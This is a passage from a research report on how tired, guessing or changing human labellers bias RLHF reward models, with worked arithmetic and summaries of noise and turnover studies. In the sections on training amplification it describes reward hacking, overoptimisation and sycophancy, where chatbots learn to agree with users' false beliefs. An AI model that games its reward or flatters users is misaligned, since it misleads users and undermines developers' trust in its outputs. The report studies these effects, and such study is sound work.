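| Established workers leave gradually, over months | Likely to weaken | Clients end whole projects, so many people leave together |
| Scores shift with the hour and the length of the session | Likely to weaken | A generous mood helps both replies in a pair; the shift remains where workers score replies separately |
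| Workers speed up as they go on | Likely to strengthen | Vendors shorten target times and remove slow workers |
| Recent items influence the next judgement | Unknown | Long tasks leave fewer recent items, but a project can keep someone on one topic for weeks |
| Accuracy stays steady over months | Likely to weaken | The evidence comes from images, where the answer is visible, and from people who could stop when tired |
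| Less accurate workers tend to drop out | Likely to weaken | Time targets may remove careful people, and cancellations remove everyone |
| Agreement falls when people label the same item far apart in time | Likely to strengthen | Projects stop for weeks and resume with different instructions |
| The output on the left has an advantage | Likely to carry over | A small advantage remained even among experienced workers, so developers still need to shuffle the sides |
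| Short breaks keep people working longer | Unknown | Demanding tasks make breaks more welcome, but tracking software can penalise them |
| Larger batches and longer pages go with less disagreement | Likely to weaken | Neither made a significant difference to rating tasks, the closest match in the original data |
| Many workers use chatbots | Unknown | Deadlines and written explanations encourage it, while bans and monitoring discourage it |

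## How inattentive labels distort a reward model

Inattentive workers may guess or follow an easy cue such as length. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the share of labels an output wins into a score gap, so it gives a rough estimate of the harm each habit does.

### Guessing

Suppose that careful workers prefer output A to output B with probability p, and that a share g of all labels are coin flips. The recorded preference for A is then

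(1 − g)p + g/2

because the careful labels go to A at the true rate and the guesses split evenly. With p = 0.8 and g = 0.2, A wins 74% of the labels instead of 80%, and the fitted score gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. A still gets the higher score, as it would with any share of guesses short of 100%.

The developer does need more labels to detect the preference. If the two outputs are nearly equal, it needs about 1/(1 − g)² times as many, where g is the share of labels that are guesses. That factor is 1.56 when a fifth of the labels are guesses. For the pair above it is about 1.88, because a 74–26 split also varies more from sample to sample than an 80–20 split. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived a matching rule for direct preference optimisation in *Provably Robust DPO*. Their upper limit on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of labels that point the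 wrong way. A guess disagrees with the careful label half the time, so ε is g/2 and the factor is 1/(1 − g). The number of labels needed grows with the square of that factor. Their proof covers a training method that corrects for a known error rate, so ordinary training may do worse.

Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the shrunken score gap more precise but doesn't restore the original gap. If 20% of labels are guesses, even a terrible output wins about 10% of its comparisons, so no gap can exceed ln(90/10), or 2.20. If careful workers would reject a reply with dangerous medical advice 99 times in 100, it should score 4.60 below a safe reply, but the guesses reduce the gap to 2.11.

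### Shortcuts

Now suppose that a share h of the labels go to the longer output regardless of its content. Out of every 100 labels on two equally good outputs, the longer one wins 50 + 50h and the shorter one 50 − 50h. If h is 0.1, the split is 55 to 45, and the reward model learns to score the longer output 0.20 higher even though the two are equally good.

The table compares this shortcut with guessing, for a pair in which the shorter output is at least as good.

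| Careful workers who prefer the shorter output | Recorded, if 10% of labels are guesses | Recorded, if 10% of labels go to the longer output |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 72% |
| 60% | 59% | 54% |
| 55% | 54.5% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |

In the third row, the shortcut reverses the order of the outputs. Most careful workers prefer the shorter output, and guessing alone would not change the order, but the shorter output gets slightly less than half of the labels when 10% of labels are chosen by length. The same reversal happens whenever between 50% and 55.6% of careful workers prefer the shorter output. At h = 0.2, the upper limit rises to 62.5%.

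More labels make this error more certain. With 100 labels on the pair in the third row, the shorter output would still come out ahead by chance about 42% of the time, but with 100,000 labels this would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

Tired workers who simply pick the longer output can distort a reward model while changing few labels. When two outputs are equally good, careful workers would pick the longer one half the time anyway. So if tired workers use this shortcut for 10% of labels (h = 0.1), only about 5% of labels differ from what careful workers would have recorded.

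Randomly placing the outputs on the left or right protects against bias from workers who pick a side without comparing them. If 10% of labels go to the left-hand output regardless of quality and the software shuffles the sides, both outputs gain equally, just as they would if 10% of labels were random guesses. Without shuffling, an output that is always on the left wins 55% of labels against an equally good one.

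Randomly assigning outputs to sides of the screen doesn't remove the effect of length on labels, because the longer output is longer on either side. The same applies to headings, a confident tone and flattery, which are also part of the text.

### When tired workers see different content

So far, g and h have been the same for every pair. But a project may give one kind of content to fresh workers and another to tired ones. Suppose workers label programming questions in the morning and an equal number of medical questions at night. They choose by length in 20% of the night labels and none of the morning ones.

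Over the whole dataset, the longer of two equally good outputs wins 55% of labels, as before. On medical questions it wins 60%, which gives a false gap of 0.41. A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the output, so it can learn to reward length only on medical questions. A developer who measured length bias across all topics would underestimate it by half for medical questions, and might wrongly conclude that it also affected programming answers.

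Guesses can also bias a reward model if they are more common on some pairs than on others. Suppose careful workers choose an accurate reply over an inaccurate one 80% of the time when tone is the same, and a friendly reply over a blunt one 75% of the time when accuracy is the same. The score gaps are then 1.39 for accuracy and 1.10 for tone. If the reward model adds the two effects, an accurate, blunt reply scores higher than a friendly, inaccurate one.

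A worker can judge tone at a glance, but checking accuracy takes effort, so tired workers might guess on 40% of the accuracy pairs and none of the tone pairs. The recorded preference for accuracy then falls to 68%, which gives a score gap of 0.75, and the friendly, wrong reply now gets the higher score. Although the mistakes in the data were random, they have biased the reward model toward tone over accuracy.

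Shuffling the items separately for each worker would solve the problem with the morning and night questions but not this one, because the accuracy pairs take more effort at any time of day.

### The rater-state model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out a more general version of this arithmetic in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. By a rater's state they mean a worker's feelings, attention and self-control at the time of labelling. Let p₀ be the preference for an output when workers are in their normal state, f the share of labels they give in an altered state, and δ the change in preference that the altered state causes. The recorded preference is

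p₀ + fδ

If workers give 20% of labels in an altered state that adds 15 percentage points to the preference, the overall shift is 3 points. A pair that should split 50 to 50 then splits 53 to 47, which creates a false score gap of 0.12. The formula covers both guessing, where δ pulls each preference towards 50%, and shortcuts such as picking the longer output, where δ always favours that output. The value of δ can also vary with the type of prompt, as with the medical questions above.

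The model also allows for workers whose states change together. People at one vendor may share deadlines, shifts and upsetting material. This doesn't alter the average shift, fδ, but it means that the labels contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of workers by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of workers in a group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With one label each from 1,000 workers, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the labels carry as much information as those of 48 unrelated people. The developer would then find it hard to measure a small bias, even though it was still there.

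Checking the reward model against fresh labels may not reveal the bias if the same workers supply those labels under the same conditions. A reward model that has learned their altered preferences will predict the fresh labels well and look accurate.

These values are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but they have not measured an effect in preference data. Most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderators, and little comes from people who compare chatbot replies. Their main prediction is narrower than the formula. They expect workers under prolonged strain to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort, and they expect models trained on these workers' labels to show this tendency most when users are in distress.

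The planned audit would compare how models answer 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral requests for information and the rest about trauma, loneliness or borderline safety questions. In a pilot, the two researchers want to try their measures on three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. The pilot would show whether the measures work, but it couldn't link the results to tired workers, because many of the preference ratings behind Tulu 3 came from another AI model, GPT-4o. A direct test would need records of what each worker had seen and how they labelled over time, and companies rarely release these.

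### How training amplifies a small error

A reward model's errors matter most once another model trains against it, because training favours outputs that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. To measure this effect, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human workers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised outputs for a small model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

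One of their methods was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward score. For this method, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Real quality peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, all of the improvement has gone.

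The gold model always chose the output that it scored higher, so the labels contained no mistakes. Inattentive workers are therefore not needed for overoptimisation, and a developer who sees it can't conclude that the labels were careless. But errors in the scores waste some of the optimisation even before the peak. If a reward score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve, the genuine share of any gain in the score is

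variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the reward model's error is a quarter of the variance in quality, 80% of the apparent gain is real, and the rest comes from picking outputs that the model overrates. Gao and colleagues found that more labels led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Extra labels should reduce the error from workers' guesses, but not a learned preference for length.

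Reinforcement learning can make that preference much more visible than it was in the labels. In an ideal version of the process, training multiplies the odds of one output against another by

e^(Δr/λ)

where Δr is the difference in their scores and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that the starting model writes a long reply half the time and an equally good short one the other half. Ten per cent of labels followed length, so the false score gap is 0.20. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long reply by about 7.4, and long replies become 88% of the output. Only 55% of the labels favoured them. With λ at 0.05, the figure would be 98%.

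Guessing makes the length bias worse, even though guesses don't favor longer responses. When guesses replace careful labels, the score gaps that reflect real differences in quality shrink, while the false advantage for length stays the same. The developer may then weaken the penalty to get the quality improvement that cleaner labels would have produced, which amplifies the length bias further.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how the same process affects chatbots' tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They proved that training makes a behaviour more common when that behaviour is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring outputs. If training is light, agreement increases when agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones.

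If the starting model hardly ever produces a behaviour, that also limits how common training can make it. In the example above, a model that began with 1% long replies would end with about 7%.

Shapira and colleagues then traced the score difference to the labels. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply can create it, because a choice between two agreeing replies doesn't show whether workers prefer agreement. If the reward model can represent workers' preferences exactly, agreeing replies get the higher average score only when workers favor agreement on average across these mixed pairs. This average is taken over log-odds, so a few very strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Careful reading of the worst outputs is therefore particularly important, since guessing shrinks strong preferences the most.

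To see how often the problem occurs, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the correcting ones. Optimising harder, by raising N in best-of-N sampling, made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

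These results support the amplification argument, but they don't show that inattention caused the bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that workers may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Tired workers might also prefer agreement because a correction has no value to them if they don't check whether it is right. The mathematics also assumes unlimited labels and ideal training, so the 88% in the length example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for a real chatbot.

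### Experiments with added errors

Researchers can damage labels on purpose, by swapping the chosen and rejected outputs in randomly picked pairs, and measure the result. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as standard practice, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of pairs. Because a guess matches the careful label half the time, swapping 10% of labels is equivalent to replacing 20% with guesses.

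In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on unaltered pairs. The average score gap between chosen and rejected outputs halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. The guessing formula gives a similar rate, 22%, for a pair with a true preference of 80%.

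When 10% of labels were swapped, the smaller model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it ranked the chosen output higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But it ranked 11% of the pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels. Nearly as many pairs must have moved from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the changes.

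Random swaps also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.22 with 10% of them swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped. Wu attributes this to greater reliance on surface features. Length is easy to detect, so the model may still learn to reward it when label errors hide subtler signs of quality. If so, random errors in the labels can strengthen a directional error already in the data.

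Wu also tried best-of-N sampling, with up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen replies with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The improvement shrank as the error rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. But the reward model trained on 50% swapped labels still gave its chosen replies higher scores as N grew, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the replies were improving.

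Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate inattention more directly in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Workers had recorded how strongly they preferred one output over another, on a seven-level scale with a tie in the middle. The researchers replaced some of these labels with random levels to represent fatigue, misunderstanding or a lack of attention. In a separate test, they moved labels one level up or down, as if workers had misjudged the strength of a preference. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test in which guessing would score 50%.

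| Share of labels altered | Replaced at random | Moved one level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm, so a worker who can't decide between "better" and "slightly better" is a minor problem. Random labels did more damage, but even with half the labels replaced, the model kept three-quarters of its lead over chance. Random labels obscure subtle preferences more than clear ones, as the arithmetic suggests. With half the labels replaced, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 63.6% on difficult chat comparisons, but only from 89.7% to 87.8% on safety comparisons.

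A very large dataset can tolerate even more inattentive labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated the 2022 experiments with labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The researchers found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, as long as the developer also lets the trained model move far enough from its starting point. In its simplest form, this rule implies that a developer who lost 36% of 100,000 labels would lose only about 2% of the gain. The rule still fitted well when the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though a good fit doesn't show how much the noise reduced quality.

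### How far the added errors resemble fatigue

Swapping labels at random simulates a worker who guesses equally often on every pair and at every hour. Errors from fatigue probably increase over a session, are more common on long and difficult pairs, and come from some workers more than others. Neither Wu nor Afsharrad and colleagues made errors more common late in a session or in long outputs. Their random errors also didn't favour any feature of the outputs, so their results can't show what happens when tired workers choose by length.

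Aouad and colleagues used errors that depend on the pair. Their gold model picked the lower-scoring output more often when the two scores were close, much as careful people disagree about close calls. This is more realistic than uniform swapping, but it represents honest uncertainty and leaves out the errors a tired worker can make on easy pairs by not reading them.

Other researchers have also criticised the assumption of uniform noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a wrong label as dependent on the content and on how the two outputs differ, and names distraction as one cause. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. The true figure depends on what counts as an error when people reasonably disagree, but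 Wu's labels were clearly far from perfect before the experiment added any mistakes.

Wu did test errors on particular kinds of pair. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, and the smaller reward model reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the labels on the clearest 30% left much of the signal intact, and the same model reversed its ranking on 23%. If tired workers make most of their mistakes on close pairs, tests with uniform noise could understate the harm. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas a worker who guesses gets half of them right, so the test is closer to a worker whose shortcut consistently picks the worse output.

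An experiment could imitate a length shortcut better by choosing a share of the pairs at random and marking the longer output in each as preferred. At a share of 10%, this would change about as many labels as the mildest setting in *PLC-DPO*. The arithmetic above predicts that it would create a lasting bias, while random swaps at that rate would create none.

Experiments with real people show another limit of added noise. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run. One version learned from a crowd's labels, and the other from error-free labels based on the task's official score. The two did about equally well over the first part of training. After the last round of labels, the version trained on the crowd's labels reached 61% of the ideal score for standing,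 compared with 96% for the version trained on error-free labels. The gaps were smaller for walking (80% and 91%) and running (53% and 60%).

Individual lapses can't explain much of this, because 50 people judged each pair and the majority vote set the label. If 20% of their labels had been guesses, the majority would still have been right on nearly every pair with a clear winner. The shortfall more likely came from something the workers had in common. By the last rounds the movements looked very similar, and Metcalf and colleagues think people could no longer tell which was closer to the goal. The crowd may also have had a different idea of what counts as standing well than the programmers who wrote the official score. When Metcalf and colleagues trained only on pairs with high agreement, the results did not meaningfully improve.

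## How worker turnover changes what the labels reward

Worker turnover can change what preference labels reward even when workers are careful and make no mistakes. Two workers may choose differently between the same pair of replies because one values detail and the other brevity. If the first worker leaves and the second takes over, later labels will reward shorter replies.

### Leniency and weights

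Workers who score outputs differ in two ways. Some are more lenient and give everything higher marks. Workers also differ in how much weight they give to qualities such as detail, brevity or caution. A simple formula separates the two:

score = a + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on measure the features of an output, such as its detail or caution. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on represent how much a particular worker values each feature. The constant a also varies by worker, and is higher for lenient workers than for strict ones.

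Suppose output A has 4 units of detail and 1 of caution, while output B has 1 unit of detail and 3 of caution. Three workers score them as follows.

| Worker | Constant | Weight on detail | Weight on caution | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, values detail | 10 | 2 | 1 | 19 | 15 |
| Lenient, values detail | 40 | 2 | 1 | 49 | 45 |
| Lenient, values caution | 40 | 1 | 3 | 47 | 50 |

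The first two workers give very different scores, but both prefer A by 4 points. When one worker compares two outputs, the constant appears in both scores and cancels:

score(A) − score(B) = w₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + w₂(f₂(A) − f₂(B)) + …

The weights workers give to detail and caution don't cancel. If a developer replaces the strict worker with the lenient one who values detail, the preference label stays the same, but the worker who values caution chooses B.

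### How much workers differ

In search ratings at Bing, Thomas and colleagues found a 13-point gap in leniency between workers at the first and third quartiles, as large as the average drift over about 12 hours of a session. In a separate analysis that allowed for time of day, the gap was 15 points, more than twice the difference between the hours when ratings were least and most lenient.

This comparison makes turnover look worse for preference labels than it is. Each worker's baseline is a constant added to all of that worker's ratings, so it cancels when the worker chooses between two pages. Two workers whose baselines are 13 points apart could therefore agree about every pair. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the pages, because workers covered almost 20 combinations of language and region and so didn't all rate the same pages. The baselines also don't show how much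 weight each worker gave to a page's age or authority, so two workers with the same baseline could still disagree about most pairs.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, score works from 1 to 5 and also compare the same works in pairs. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, though each group saw different paintings. The researchers then ranked the paintings by each expert's judgements. Agreement between the experts' rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for scores. Leniency can't explain the lower figure, because adding a constant to all of an expert's scores doesn't change the ranking. One reason may be that the coarse scale gives many paintings the same score. The experts did not fully agree even when comparing pairs, which could reflect differences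 in taste as well as mistakes.

The best evidence on how individuals weigh different features of chatbot replies comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which crowd workers talked to several chatbots at once and rated up to four replies to each opening message. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. It compares only replies that the same person rated in the same conversation, so differences in how leniently people rate don't affect the results. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to several features, especially length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation.

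These differences are hard to spot in a new worker. PRISM's participants also rated the importance of seven general qualities, such as factual accuracy and safety, but their priorities among these did not predict how they felt about length, so a vendor that screened replacements with such a questionnaire would not learn whether they liked long answers. A short trial would not help much either, because a typical participant held only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's weights well. Professional workers may differ less, since PRISM's participants rated replies to their own messages without an employer's guidelines.

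A developer may also swap one kind of worker for another. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied this with MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of outputs. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other, and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Their answers differed in any way on 23.6%, including pairs where only one group called a tie.

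Chance could produce a similar number of opposite winners. Suppose all four people come from a single pool in which 80% prefer output A on every pair. If the first two agree with each other and so do the last two, the two verdicts will still be opposite 11% of the time. The 9.2% therefore doesn't prove that experts and crowd workers have different tastes.

Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of chance. Switching from experts to crowd workers typically changed a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, and the ranking of the six models in the dataset stayed the same. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread over the same range, the switch would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank. Jha also expects the switch to harm reward models more than rankings because reward models learn from individual labels, but did not train one. A reward model also averages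 over pairs, through the features that outputs share, so the change in win rates may indicate the harm better than the 9.2% does.

### When the mix of workers changes

Suppose that some workers love detail and choose the longer of two outputs 70% of the time, while the others choose it 30% of the time. If detail-lovers supply 70% of the labels, the longer output wins

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%

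Then some of them leave, and the detail-lovers' share of the labels falls to 40%. The longer output now wins

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The majority now prefers the shorter output instead of the longer one, though nobody has changed their mind. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these percentages move the reward model's score gap from 0.32 in favour of the longer output to 0.16 in favour of the shorter one.

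Reinforcement learning can turn this into a much larger change in the chatbot's replies. In the previous section's idealised setting (λ = 0.1), a model that starts out writing long and short replies equally often would write long ones 96% of the time after training with the first reward model and 17% of the time after training with the second.

The change would be hard to detect from how often workers agree. If each person's choices are independent, two random workers agree on 51.3% of these pairs before the turnover and 50.3% after it. Gold questions would not reveal the change either, because both kinds of worker can reject an output that is plainly worse.

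A few departures can reverse the majority preference when a few people supply most of the labels. If each worker supplies 4% of the labels, replacing five workers who prefer detail with five who prefer brevity lowers the longer output's share of the labels to 50%, and a sixth replacement gives the shorter output a majority. But if the newcomers have the same mix of tastes as the people who left, even complete turnover doesn't change the result on average.

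### Workers, models and tasks change together

In real projects, other things usually change along with the workers. Developers collect preference labels in rounds, because a reward model trained on an old chatbot's outputs can lose accuracy on a newer one's. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes this process for an early Anthropic assistant, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes it for Meta's chat models.

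| | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Three stages, with roughly weekly model updates in the last | 14 weekly batches |
| Source of the outputs | The starting model, then the best of several samples, then successive RLHF models | The latest versions of the chat model |
| Workers | The mix changed, and quality probably improved | More people joined, and existing workers got faster |
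| Tasks | Attempts to provoke harmful replies almost stopped after the first stage | More conversations had several turns |
| Labels | Became harder to predict, with accuracy of 74%, 70% and 67% in the three stages | Included more near-ties |

Anthropic's researchers took the falling accuracy as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart. New workers with different tastes could also have caused it. The near-ties in Meta's data are also ambiguous, since they would increase if the models improved or if the new workers were less decisive.

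Suppose the longer output wins 58% of comparisons in one round and 46% in the next. The new workers may prefer brevity, but the new model may also have started to pad its long replies, and the old workers would have liked those less too. New guidelines that warn against wordiness, or a batch of prompts that ask for quick facts, would also lower the percentage. The developer could look at people who worked in both rounds, but only if it kept worker identifiers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that datasets available to outside researchers often lack them.

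Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether it helps to keep collecting labels on improved models, but warned that changes in their workforce complicated the answer. In a controlled experiment, they trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of data collection and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Workers clearly preferred the second assistant.

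The experiment controls for dataset size and training settings, but the later comparisons came from a different mix of workers as well as from better models. If the later workers did most of the judging between the two assistants, the second assistant also had the advantage of learning from their choices.

Workers' expectations can change too. The gaps between some of Anthropic's models were smaller than in an earlier experiment. The researchers thought this was mainly because they had changed how they generated replies, but that the workers might also have been different or have got used to better models.

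OpenAI had worried about such drift in an earlier project on summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports no clear drift on comparisons that the researchers repeated across batches, even as they hired new workers. That is reassuring, but the workers were comparing model summaries with human-written ones, so the test could miss a change in taste that affected both equally.

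How quickly turnover affects a model also depends on which labels the developer uses. If the two rounds in the example are the same size and the developer combines them, the longer output wins 52% of the labels and keeps its lead. If the developer trains only on the second round, the longer output loses. Meta used both approaches over six rounds for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation. Keeping old labels slows the effect of turnover, but the tastes of workers who left long ago continue to influence the reward model.

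### Reward models tested on new workers

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model can predict the choices of workers whose labels it was not trained on. They divided InstructGPT's workers into five groups, trained a reward model on labels from four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each group as the test group, using three random seeds. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by workers in the training groups (± 0.4 points) and 69.6% of choices by workers in the test group (± 0.9). An appendix swaps the two figures, but the main text's version makes more sense, because a model should do better on workers whose labels it was trained on.

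The 2.8-point drop is an eighth of the reward model's margin over random guessing. The project's workers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted an unfamiliar worker's choices almost as well as a colleague would have. This is good evidence that the reward models had learned mostly shared preferences, at least among people who had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. It is much weaker evidence for workers from a new vendor, or for those who join a year later under different guidelines.

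A small change in average accuracy can also result from a large change on one kind of pair. In the changing-pool example, a reward model that has learned to favour the longer output would match the old workers' labels 58% of the time and the new workers' labels 46% of the time, a drop of 12 points. If such pairs made up 23% of the data and nothing changed on the rest, overall accuracy would fall by 2.8 points, as it did for InstructGPT. There is no evidence that this happened, but overall accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish it from a slight loss on every kind of pair.

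Ouyang and colleagues also asked their second, unscreened group of workers to judge the finished models. These workers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. But the original team preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and people with quite different tastes can agree when one model is so much better. The result doesn't show whether the two groups would agree on pairs of good replies. The researchers called the experiment preliminary.

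Other kinds of training data can depend much more on individual workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowd workers. In one of them, the science question set OpenBookQA, one person wrote 24% of the examples. Giving a language model the identity of each example's writer raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. In a separate test, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on questions by people absent from the training data than on a random selection of questions.

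Geva and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar writers' questions were just harder. They took each of the most productive writers in turn and moved some of that person's examples into the training data, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the person's other examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in a second dataset of common-sense questions, so the model had done worse before because it had not learned the writer's habits. The effect was marginal in the third and largest dataset, which had about 400,000 examples from 380 people.

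These results don't carry over directly to preference data, because choosing between two chatbot replies doesn't give a model a writing style to recognise the way writing a question does. But for both Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2, the workers who chose between the replies also wrote the prompts. A reward model could therefore learn to associate a worker's way of writing prompts with that worker's taste in replies, and keep applying that taste to similar prompts after the worker has left. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference data.

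Changing vendors may carry a similar risk. *Llama 2* reports that model performance differed markedly depending on which vendor supplied the data, but that data consisted of replies workers wrote, rather than preference labels.

### Reward models with weights for each worker

If weights differ between workers, a reward model can learn each worker's weights separately. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula at the start of this section, but without the constant, which can't be estimated from paired choices. The model learns one set of features from everyone's labels and a set of weights for each worker. When a new person arrives, a developer can keep the features fixed and estimate only that person's weights. In the paper's experiments, 30 labels from the new person were enough for this to work well.

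Most of these experiments used simulated workers. Each worker either liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as length or the number of adverbs, so two workers could have completely opposite tastes. Another set of tests used existing reward models as the workers, and the method matched or beat an ordinary reward model in most cases.

The gains have been much smaller with real people. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved the prediction of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved it by 1.11 points. They also cite a project that re-recruited 530 of the same participants two years later and found that training on a person's own preferences brought only marginal gains.

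If knowing who made a choice hardly helps predict it, replacing one worker with another should usually make little difference. But six conversations per person may be too few to show how much individual weights matter. Small differences can also shift the average label if most newcomers differ in the same direction.

### What turnover can improve

New workers can make a narrow pool more representative. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, and no number of extra labels from them could have shown what other people prefer. Barreto and colleagues proved a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. The limit depends mainly on

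(V₁/n + V₂)/m

where m is the number of workers and n is the number of labels from each. V₁ is how much the model's error varies among one worker's labels, and V₂ is how much its average error varies from worker to worker. More labels per worker shrink the first term but leave V₂/m unchanged, so only more workers can reduce it. With a fixed budget, the best plan by this measure is to collect one label each from as many people as possible.

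The proof assumes that the workers are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. Turnover brings this benefit only if newcomers have preferences that were missing from the pool, so a vendor that keeps recruiting similar people gains little.

More varied workers can also make a reward model worse. *PrefMoE* (2026) kept the number of preference labels the same and increased the pool from 10 to 100 simulated workers. Some reward models did worse with the larger pool, one of them much worse, while a design with several specialised parts performed about the same. But the models were learning control tasks with a fixed measure of success, where a worker with unusual tastes is a source of error. The result may not apply to chatbots, whose users have no single correct taste.

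Turnover can also remove careless workers. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a label from someone who guesses 10% of the time carries 2.25 times as much information as one from someone who guesses 40% of the time when the two outputs are nearly equal. OpenAI fired its lowest-performing workers during the summary project, and Anthropic banned a few people for very poor work. Deleting labels a developer has already paid for is less useful. When OpenAI's researchers left out labels from workers with poorer agreement, the reward model did not improve, presumably because even careless labels contain some information.

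A developer who uses agreement to decide whom to dismiss may lose careful workers and keep ones who guess. In the example's original pool, where 70% of labels come from detail-lovers, a detail-lover agrees with a random colleague on 53% of these pairs, someone who guesses on 50%, and a careful worker who prefers brevity on only 47%. A developer who looked only at such pairs would dismiss the careful workers who prefer brevity first. Once they had gone, the longer output would win 70% of the labels instead of 58%, and agreement would rise. Anthropic avoided this problem by choosing workers for the quality of their own writing, though that could also favour people with a particular taste in replies.

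## What has been measured in preference data

Much of the evidence so far comes from other kinds of work or from errors that researchers added on purpose. Researchers can find lapses in preference data more directly by giving a worker the same item twice and checking whether the answer changes. Few public datasets were designed to include these repeats, but some contain accidental ones.

### The same worker and the same reply

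Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for repeats. In PRISM, crowd workers rated chatbot replies on a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 workers rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 requests. Neither dataset repeats a choice between two outputs, so even these datasets provide only indirect evidence about preference labels.

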